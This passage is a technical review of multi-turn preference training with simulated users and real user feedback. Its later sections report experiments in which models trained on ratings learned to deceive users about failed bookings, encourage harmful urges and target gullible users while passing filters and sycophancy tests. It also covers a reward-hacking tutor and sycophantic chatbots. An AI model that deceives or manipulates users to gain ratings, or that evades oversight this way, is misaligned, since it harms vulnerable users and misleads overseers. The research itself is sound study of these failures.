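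Ordinary multi-turn RLHF didn't teach the teacher to find out the student's preference. The classifier did better than chance mainly because students sometimes volunteered it. The reward model gives the same score whichever type the student is, so adapting to the student earns no extra reward. Wan and colleagues conclude that optimizing this reward makes the teaching less personal.

They therefore added a reward at every turn for increasing the probability that the classifier assigns to the student's true type. If $p_t$ is that probability after turn $t$, the extra reward for the next turn is $p_{t+1} - p_t$. Over a conversation, these differences add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the teacher gains no extra reward just by prolonging the lesson. When the researchers instead rewarded the probability itself at each turn, conversations became longer.

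Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the teacher trained with the extra reward to be better adapted to the student than the RLHF teacher in 75% of comparisons. But it preferred the new teacher's conversations overall in only 40%. A version that rewarded increases in $\log p_t$ beat the RLHF teacher on both measures, with 74% for adaptation and 57.5% for overall preference.

Another version rewarded the teacher for making the classifier confident, whether or not its guess was right. This teacher pushed every student towards hands-on activities. In one sample, a student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies, "Perfect! I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and proposes building experiments. The student then says they learn best by doing things. That answer may only show that the simulated student plays its role badly, but it also gives the classifier evidence for the type the teacher was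 promoting.

With students who preferred stories, the judge considered the pushy teacher better adapted than the RLHF teacher in only 0.5% of comparisons. But when it judged overall quality by the original experiment's criteria, it preferred the pushy teacher's conversations with these students 65.5% of the time.

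## Comparing replies by how the conversation turns out

In Education Dialogue, playing a conversation out before choosing between two replies worked no better than forecasting how it would turn out. The judge had to decide which of two finished lessons was better overall. Three other methods also train on pairs of single replies and pick the better reply by what follows it, but each scores something narrower: whether users get the answer they were looking for, whether a joint task succeeds without demanding much of the user, or whether a student can answer the tutor's next question.

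### Asking what the user means

The answer to "Who won the football championship?" depends on whether the user means American football or soccer. Language models usually pick one meaning and answer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that ordinary preference labels encourage this. An annotator who sees only the two candidate replies has to guess how the conversation would go after a clarifying question, and may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much.

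Their "double-turn" labels let the exchange continue first. Suppose $k$ users ask the same question, and user $i$ expects the answer $y_i$. If the candidate reply is a clarifying question $q$, each simulated user responds to it, and a second model then gives that user a final answer $\hat{y}_i$. The score is the share of users who get the answer they expected:

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{EM}(\hat{y}_i, y_i),$$

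where EM, for exact match, is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. A direct answer is the same for everyone, so its score is the share of users who expected it. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

If three of five users mean American football, a direct answer about American football scores 0.6. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the second model can answer both versions. If it can answer only the American one, asking also scores 0.6, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie. The label therefore depends both on whether the user's question is ambiguous and on what the model can do with their reply.

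The data came from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches with answers from up to five annotators, and AmbigQA, which adds answers for other interpretations of the searches. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned three base models on clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then had each model write six candidate questions per search and trained it on pairs of these with DPO. The main baseline labelled the same candidates with Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, whose ratings are not based on what follows the question. Another baseline ranked the candidates by how probable the expected answers became after the user's reply.

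The table shows F1, which measures how well the final answers match the expected ones, on 1,960 test questions. When a model asks for clarification, an answer counts only if it reaches the right user:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO on Starling's labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
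| Always asks, DPO on answer probabilities | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, DPO on double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO on double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels beat Starling's by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The candidates were the same, so the difference must come from the labels. Using a separate answering model probably helped too. DPO didn't change that model, so the labels stayed accurate as the questions improved. In Education Dialogue, by contrast, the played-out labels became outdated as the teacher changed. Merging the two models into one lowered F1 by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

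The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. The last version of Llama 2 answered 44% of the questions directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when that 44% was chosen at random.

This score measures one part of the user state, the user's intention. It is fixed before the conversation starts, so the model can't score better by talking someone into a different question. But the simulated user receives the expected answer and bases its reply on it, whereas someone who really wants to know who won a championship can't drop hints about the winner. In the tests, the researchers rejected replies that contained the answer itself, but a vaguer hint could still get through.

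This may partly explain why always asking a clarifying question raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions, where users have no second meaning to rule out. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general.

### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by simulated futures

Many requests are incomplete rather than ambiguous. Someone who wants help with an article may not yet know what tone or length they want. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to work such things out with the user. They score a reply $a$ to history $s$ by its "multiturn-aware reward", the expected score of the conversation that follows:

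$$\text{MR}(a \mid s, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(s, a, \text{future} \mid g)\big],$$

where $g$ is the user's goal. The score of a conversation has three parts:

$$R^* = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement}.$$

The score has three parts. The first is task success, which is measured by comparing the result with a reference solution. The second is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The third is engagement, which a language model rates from 0 to 1. To estimate a reply's expected score, the researchers sample three continuations of the conversation, each at most two turns long, and average their scores.

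GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given the goal, such as a finished article, and acts like someone who wants something similar. Its instructions are to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and end the chat when satisfied.

The three tasks are writing documents, coding and solving mathematics problems. For the first training set, GPT-4o wrote several replies at each turn, and their rewards determined the winner and the loser. The conversation then continued from the winner, so these pairs contain few histories in which the assistant has already made mistakes. Each task had 500 training conversations of about five turns.

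The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in four ways. Fine-tuning on the best replies and offline DPO both used this fixed dataset. PPO then continued from the fine-tuned model, and online DPO from the offline one, with the model in training writing the new replies. The baselines were the original model and the same model with a prompt telling it to be proactive. Each cell gives the task score followed by a rating of interactivity by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both out of 100. The task scores are textual similarity to the original article (BLEU), the share of coding tests passed, and accuracy:

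| Model | Documents | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 32.2 / 46.0 | 9.3 / 22.0 | 11.0 / 44.0 |
| Proactive prompt | 35.0 / 62.0 | 11.0 / 33.7 | 12.5 / 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 35.2 / 68.0 | 11.7 / 42.0 | 13.5 / 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 / 78.0 | 14.0 / 40.7 | 13.0 / 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 / 82.0 | 12.3 / 46.7 | 15.5 / 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 / 92.0 | 13.0 / 52.0 | 16.5 / 60.0 |

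The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is online DPO's average relative gain over the proactive prompt. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. PPO did better than online DPO on documents and code, but online DPO had the highest interactivity on every task.

Interactivity rose the most, partly because the reward includes it. In the document task, BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 1, differ by only a few hundredths between models, but interactivity can differ by several tenths, so it can easily decide which reply wins. The published instructions for judging interactivity give the top rating to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions.

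Looking ahead seems to help beyond this. In the document task, all three versions of the reward that included future turns beat a version with the same components but no future turns, and longer windows generally did better.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply asks which options the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher. Both replies score zero on task success alone, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The question scores higher in simulated continuations of the conversation, because the user's answer leads to code that passes every test.

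Wu and colleagues say that earlier methods, including REFUEL, differ from their reward by learning only from correlations in finished conversations. This seems unfair to REFUEL, which also continues a conversation separately from each of two replies. Two differences are clearer. CollabLLM averages scores over several short continuations, while REFUEL runs one continuation to the end of the conversation. In CollabLLM, DPO then uses the scores only to label one reply as better than the other.

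### The study with real users

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each one a blog post, story or personal statement to write. Participants chose a topic from a list and had at least eight exchanges with one of three assistants: the original model, the model with the proactive prompt, or CollabLLM. Participants using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those using the original model. They spent 15.6% less time than those using the model with the proactive prompt, which often asked unnecessary questions.

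Of CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their finished document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. Ratings of the original model fell in later turns, while CollabLLM's rose. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

This is much stronger evidence than the simulated results, because real people also preferred the model. It covers satisfaction and time spent, the parts of the user state that the reward is meant to capture through engagement and token counts. It is weaker evidence about writing quality, because the only ratings came from the people who had just written the text. An assistant that made people feel more involved might raise those ratings without improving the text.

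### Tutoring: will the student answer correctly?

Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, built DPO pairs for a mathematics tutor. They score each candidate reply by

$$\text{score} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\, r.$$

Here $y$ is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct, and $r$ is GPT-4o's rating of the reply's teaching quality, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The rating covers whether the reply is accurate, moves the student forward, identifies the error, gives a useful hint, encourages the student and avoids revealing the final answer. The researchers set $\lambda = 0.5$ and paired two replies only when their scores differed by more than 0.1.

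The prediction comes from LLMKT, a language model that estimates from the dialogue so far which skills the student has mastered. Because LLMKT doesn't write a student's reply, the label doesn't depend on a single sampled response, but it is still a forecast, as in one of the Education Dialogue conditions. Given one turn that the student answered correctly and one that the student didn't, LLMKT assigns the correct one a higher probability about 76% of the time.

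The dialogues came from MathDial, in which crowd workers tutor students played by GPT-3.5. At each turn, the candidates were the human tutor's reply and replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then applied DPO to 9,662 pairs. They tested it on 3,101 tutor turns:

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Teaching, out of 10 |
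|---|---:|---:|
| Human tutors in MathDial | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Fine-tuned on human tutors' replies | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's replies | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

DPO raised the predicted chance of a correct answer by 0.18 and brought the teaching score almost level with GPT-4o's, mainly because the trained tutor asked easier, more concrete questions. In one dialogue, a student is working out the profit on strawberries that cost \$50 a dozen and sell for \$30 a half dozen. GPT-4o calculates the profit per half dozen and asks for the total, while the trained tutor asks what 50 divided by 2 is. Both replies get 10 for teaching, but LLMKT predicts a correct answer with probability 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained tutor's. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their scores are 0.795 and 0.92, which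 differ enough to form a pair.

The simpler question may be good teaching, because the student had confused dozens with half dozens. But $y$ rises whether the student has learned more or just faces an easier task. If a student has a 40% chance of working out the profit and a 95% chance of dividing 50 by 2, switching questions raises $y$ by 0.55 before the student has learned anything. The teaching score limits this effect, and Scarlatos and colleagues included it partly to discourage oversimplified replies. Increasing $\lambda$ generally raised the predicted chance of a correct answer and lowered the teaching score.

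The score is meant to reflect the student's knowledge, but no real student took part. Two university students acted as raters. At 50 points in ten dialogues, they ranked replies from human tutors, GPT-4o and the trained model by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. The trained model had the best average rank, 1.75, compared with 2.13 for GPT-4o and 2.12 for human tutors. However, the raters hardly agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.06 between their rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Their agreement with LLMKT averaged 0.08.

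### How simulated users differ from real ones

All three methods depend on simulated users, either to reply during training or to supply the student data. Since 2025, several studies have compared simulated users with real people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The same customer service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%. 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulators also tended to supply all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake.

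Their ratings were lenient too. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on seeming human and on willingness to use it again. Automatic checks of the outcome didn't match people's judgments either. Participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check were successful.

Simulated users may also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the user could shift an agent's success rate by 9 points. Tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones.

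For tutoring, the most worrying difference is that simulated students rarely make the same mistakes as real ones, so a tutor that practises on them will seldom encounter the misconceptions it needs to correct. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what real students wrote next in online mathematics lessons. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same error only 2.2% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B reached 8.2% after fine-tuning on real dialogues. Further training with DPO, on pairs chosen by the average of seven measures of realism including this one, reduced the figure to 5.8% but improved the other six measures.

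*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides more favourable evidence, based on 909 conversations between people and assistants about mathematics and document writing. Simulators that received a profile of the user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 on both tasks. So simulators can be fairly good at ranking finished assistants even when their behaviour is unrealistic. They need to be more reliable for training, because optimizing for high scores can favour replies that score well only because the simulator is wrong.

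### Does a more realistic user train a better assistant?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by changing only the simulated user during training. They trained their assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, with GRPO on ratings of whole conversations. Three simulators used a larger model instructed to act as a user. The first wrote every user message, the second began with a real user's opening message, and the third also took on a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was the same larger model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

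The table gives each assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant on WildBench, which asks for the next reply in a real conversation, and its average rating out of 100 with two of the simulators:

| Simulated user in training | WildBench win rate | With the first role-player | With the fine-tuned user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-player | 55.4 | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player, real opening | 59.9 | 87.6 | 78.2 |
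| Role-player, personality | 61.3 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4 | 88.7 | 82.5 |

In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages won 58.1%. Using a larger model as the simulator helped when it was fine-tuned on real messages, but gave no clear benefit when it was only instructed to act as a user.

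This seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which was also trained with a simulated user but still pleased real users. The studies differ in their models, their rewards and what participants judged. Suh and colleagues showed two replies side by side at every turn and asked which was better, so participants had to judge a question from the assistant before seeing whether it helped. CollabLLM's participants rated longer stretches of conversation with one assistant. The newer study by Suh and colleagues may therefore undervalue replies whose benefits appear later, but it shows that a large gain with a simulated user may not carry over to people.

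Fine-tuning on real messages isn't a complete solution either, because learning how people talk to a chatbot doesn't teach a model to pursue a particular customer's request. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B, another simulator trained on WildChat, scored 62.0 out of 100 for realism. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general-purpose model, scored 76.0, and people compared with one another scored 92.7. UserLM-8B sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as the customer service agent.

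### DIAL: using DPO to train the user

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, apply DPO to the simulated user instead of the assistant. They work on Ash, a mental health support chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, and start by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. A second model, the discriminator, reads a session and estimates after each user message the probability $p_t$ that the user is real. The reward for a message is the change in the log-odds:

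$$r_t = \log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log \frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

If a message lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, its reward is about $-1.39$. The method takes the two messages with the lowest rewards in a session, samples eight alternatives for each, and builds pairs in which the winner has a positive reward and the loser a negative one. After DPO, the method trains a new discriminator to recognise the improved simulator, and the process repeats.

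After three rounds, people who compared a real session with a simulated one identified the real one 55% of the time, down from 67%. The simulator also became better at predicting how often different chatbots make mistakes such as misunderstanding the user. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between simulated and real rates of these mistakes rose from 0.53 after fine-tuning to 0.82 after the second round, then fell to 0.78 after the third. General-purpose models without fine-tuning simulated users who agreed too often, talked too readily about changing their lives and almost never became hostile.

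These are tests of prediction. In the paper's one example of training on simulated data, the company had used DPO on synthetic examples of problems from its simulator, hoping to make three chatbots less prone to them. With real users, the problem rate instead rose from 2.71% to 3.56% for one chatbot. The changes for the other two, a rise from 2.32% to 2.64% and a fall from 1.54% to 1.42%, were within the range of chance. Simulated sessions had predicted a rise for all three, so the company could have used them to decide against the change. Zhu and colleagues ran this check with the fine-tuned simulator, before any rounds of DIAL.

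The problem labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 identified problems in both real and simulated sessions, but in a sample of real sessions, a human reviewer agreed with only 45.2% of the problems it found.

DIAL's simulated users have another limitation for studying how a chatbot changes people. Each one receives a summary of the real session it is meant to recreate, including the topics and emotional tone. The summary pulls the simulated user towards the original mood, even if a chatbot other than the one in that session would have calmed the person or made them more distressed.

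### Errors that a model can exploit

A simulated user can be unrealistic without harming the comparison. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the score that reply $a$ would lead to with real people, and $b(s,a)$ the simulator's error. The difference between two replies to the same history is then

$$[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')] + [b(s,a) - b(s,a')].$$

If the simulator inflates both replies' scores equally, the errors cancel, but unequal errors can change which reply is preferred. Suppose a clarifying question leads to a score of 9 if the user answers it and 3 if they ignore it, while a direct answer leads to 7. If real users answer the question 60% of the time, its expected score is 6.6, so the direct answer should be preferred. With a simulated user who always answers, the question scores 9 and is preferred instead.

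The studies above suggest several errors of this kind:

- **Simulated users cooperate too readily.** This makes questions look more useful than they are. On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 27.7% of questions that were already clear, up from 9.6% before training. One participant in the user study complained of having to repeat information.
- **They have information that real users lack.** The simulated user in the clarification experiment has the expected answer, and CollabLLM's has the finished article. A model can learn to ask questions that draw out this hidden text, but a person with only a rough idea has no such text to reveal.
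- **They seldom object.** A confident mistake then costs the assistant little, and some simulated users even reward harmful answers.
- **A predicted student can succeed without learning.** The tutor can raise the prediction by asking something easier.

Testing an assistant with a simulator it hasn't trained on can expose some of these errors. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player was 0.2 points behind the best assistant when both talked to that role-player, but 9.6 points behind when both talked to the fine-tuned user simulator. Two simulators can still give similar results because they share a flaw, and many are too polite.

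## Training on users' own ratings: manipulation in simulated conversations

In most of the experiments so far, one model plays the user and another model or a program scores the conversation. Companies can also get labels more cheaply from users, who click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings, using simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, a model that had started out almost harmless was encouraging users to take drugs and lying about failed bookings.

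### KTO: learning from single ratings

A thumbs-up applies to one reply. The user never saw an alternative, so there is no preference pair for DPO to train on. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), the method that M-KTO extends to whole trajectories. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, gives the loss for a reply with log-ratio $\ell$ as

$$w = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\big) & \text{if the reply is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0)) & \text{if it is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

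The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference policy on average. Training pushes the log-ratios of desirable replies above $z_0$ and those of undesirable replies below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of reply counts. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

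Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and both weights are 1. A liked reply with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.1) \approx 0.475$, and a disliked reply with a log-ratio of $-3$ has a loss of $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.401$. Both losses were 0.5 at the start of training. The partition function does not cancel because there is no second reply to the same history, so KTO leaves it out and compares each reply with the reference point instead.

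KTO suits feedback from a live product, where one kind of rating may be much rarer than the other. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method was competitive with DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it could match or beat DPO even with only one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones.

### How a later rating reaches an earlier message

In each round, the current model talks to simulated users. After each assistant message, a language model playing the user rates it from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues average these ratings over the conversation, though another of their appendices describes a sum, which gives the same ranking when conversations are equally long. They count the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discard the rest. They then train the model on the selected conversations with KTO, and the new model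 begins the next round.

The loss treats each assistant message in a selected conversation as a separate training example, but all of them get the same label, based on the conversation's average rating. Suppose an encouraging first message gets a rating of 6 and the next message gets 9, for an average of 7.5. In another conversation, a cautious first message and the message after it both get 7. If the cut-off for a thumbs-up is 7.4, only the first conversation passes. Its opening message counts as desirable even though it got a lower rating than the cautious one.

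The researchers ran only one conversation from each starting situation, so the best and worst conversations involve different users. A message can therefore get a good label partly because the user was easy to please. Comparing two replies to the same conversation history would remove this effect.

### What the model learned

The starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training. Williams and colleagues trained it separately in four kinds of conversation:

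| Conversation | Assistant turns | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | The user describes an urge, such as gambling, theft or drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | 2 | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice | 2 | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and later reports back | To leave out the risks and make the harmful choice more likely |
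| Politics | 1 | The user's question reveals a political outlook | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considers selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to hide it. In the booking conversations, the model invents successful bookings, although its instructions were not to give any ticket details after a failed search.

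KTO finds new behaviour only by sampling replies and reinforcing the ones that score well. The original model almost never gave harmful replies, except in some of the advice conversations, so the researchers were surprised that this was enough for it to learn harmful behaviour. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. A model trained to imitate the best-rated conversations did too, which suggests that the ratings caused the problem more than KTO did.

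### Why one turn was enough

In the therapy and politics conversations, the assistant wrote only one reply, so no later rating could reward it for changing the user. It still learned to behave harmfully. A short horizon doesn't protect against this when users rate the replies themselves, because even a rating of a single reply includes the user's reaction to it. An outside judge would have to guess that reaction.

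The user's beliefs can also change between reading a reply and rating it. If the assistant writes that a flight is booked, the user believes it and rates the reply accordingly. Giving two replies the same history would not remove this effect. If one of two identical users reads an honest report of the error and the other reads a false confirmation, the second gives the higher rating. The partition function would cancel in a DPO pair built from these ratings, but the pair would still teach the model to lie.

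In the advice conversations, the model can also raise its ratings by influencing what the user does next. The assistant's first message affects whether the user tries the harmful activity. In the simulation, users who try it enjoy it, tell the assistant so and tend to rate the following message more highly. Averaging the ratings then credits the first message with part of that increase. This incentive to influence the user depends on the longer label horizon, because a rating of the first message alone would come before the user acted.

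Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. They attribute both results to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much training on longer conversations adds to the danger.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides further evidence that a single message is enough. El and Zou trained two models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, using the choices of 20 simulated readers. Harmful content increased in nine-tenths of their comparisons, though often from a low level. For example, the share of Qwen3 8B's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training method.

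Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of comparisons. Misrepresentation in those pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so false claims probably explain little of the preference.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people who describe an addiction to a chatbot presumably don't want it encouraged, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported their harmful plans, and the other users gave high ratings to replies that discouraged such plans. The assistant could read notes about each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

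Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice. To see why, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and discouragement 3, while other users rate them 2 and 8. Discouraging everyone gives an average rating of 7.90, encouraging everyone gives 2.14, and encouraging only the gameable users gives 8.02. Targeting gameable users is therefore the best strategy, but its average is only 0.12 higher than that of discouraging everyone, so a company watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice.

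The model could learn to target gullible users without reading that they were gullible. In a version with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red. In another version, the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled to distinguish the groups in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns.

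When the openings were identical, the model had to distinguish gameable users from others by what they wrote later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. A longer conversation can therefore make targeting easier by revealing more about the user, separately from its effect on the label.

### Filters and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This had little effect, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

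They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful conversations but labelled them undesirable. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

The filter failed for two reasons. In the therapy and politics conversations, it removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice conversations, it missed many subtle cases. It stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was given the failed tool call and instructions explaining that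 hiding an error was deceptive.

Standard tests also missed much of the change. Two of them measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer, and the other checks whether it praises work more when the user likes it or wrote it. A third test measures toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved some scores without making the therapy model less harmful.

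The tests probably missed the targeting because they didn't include the cues that triggered it. The harmful behaviour carried over to new topics, and sometimes to other kinds of conversation. For example, a model trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings. Checking replies to prompts like those used in training revealed the open encouragement of harm, but only a company with access to those prompts can run this check.

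Newer studies test for manipulation directly. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 multi-turn scenarios, although its users are simulated too. Jiang, Li and colleagues (*The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, 2026) gave customer service assistants a hidden business goal, such as persuading an airline passenger to take a voucher worth less than the refund. They compared customers who said money was extremely tight with customers who said it wasn't an issue, and did the same for anxiety and two other vulnerabilities.

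Of the 15 models, 12 used a customer's distress or money problems to promote the hidden goal. GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. The models were instructed to pursue the goal, so the experiment doesn't show what training on ratings would do. Many current models can already exploit such disclosures, though, and training on ratings could reinforce that skill.

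Jiang and colleagues also found that this behaviour is hard to detect. Classifiers trained for the task distinguished exploitative sales messages from ordinary ones with 79% accuracy. General-purpose language models without that training averaged at most 62%, which may help explain why GPT-4o-mini was a poor filter.

### What the simulation assumed

Models, not real users, rated the conversations in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The rating instructions for bookings describe a user who doesn't like errors. Those for therapy conversations about overspending describe a gameable user who wants the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The researchers therefore assumed that some users reward harmful replies. Their experiments show how readily a model learns to exploit such users, but not how common they are.

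The researchers acknowledge that their ratings don't represent real users in every setting, but consider them plausible for at least a minority of users. They call the advice set-up unrealistic because harmful actions lead to good experiences and higher ratings. The booking tool also fails every time. They argue that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be costly and might be unethical.

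Simulation may also distort how a user and a model influence each other. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations and found that real people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. In real conversations, sycophancy from either the person or the model tended to increase the other's. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less sycophantic in its next message. Ratings of long simulated conversations may therefore be a poor guide to how people and models would affect each other.

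### Ratings from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on the heart reactions that people can add to single replies. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the original. Its helpfulness score was 16% lower.

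The chatbot had become more cheerful and had learned to end conversations. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so a goodbye was more likely to receive one. Sometimes the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to users who were still writing.

This is much milder than encouraging drug use, but it shows a model exploiting real users' ratings. The label covered a single reply, and it discouraged questions whose value appears only later. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, so it offered little protection against pleasing falsehoods.

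In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and its changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* also reports that offline evaluations and tests with users had looked good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

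*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

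The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had occurred. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still had above-average ratings. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. Users can give a thumbs-down when they notice a harm, but they have no reason to if they still believe the falsehood.

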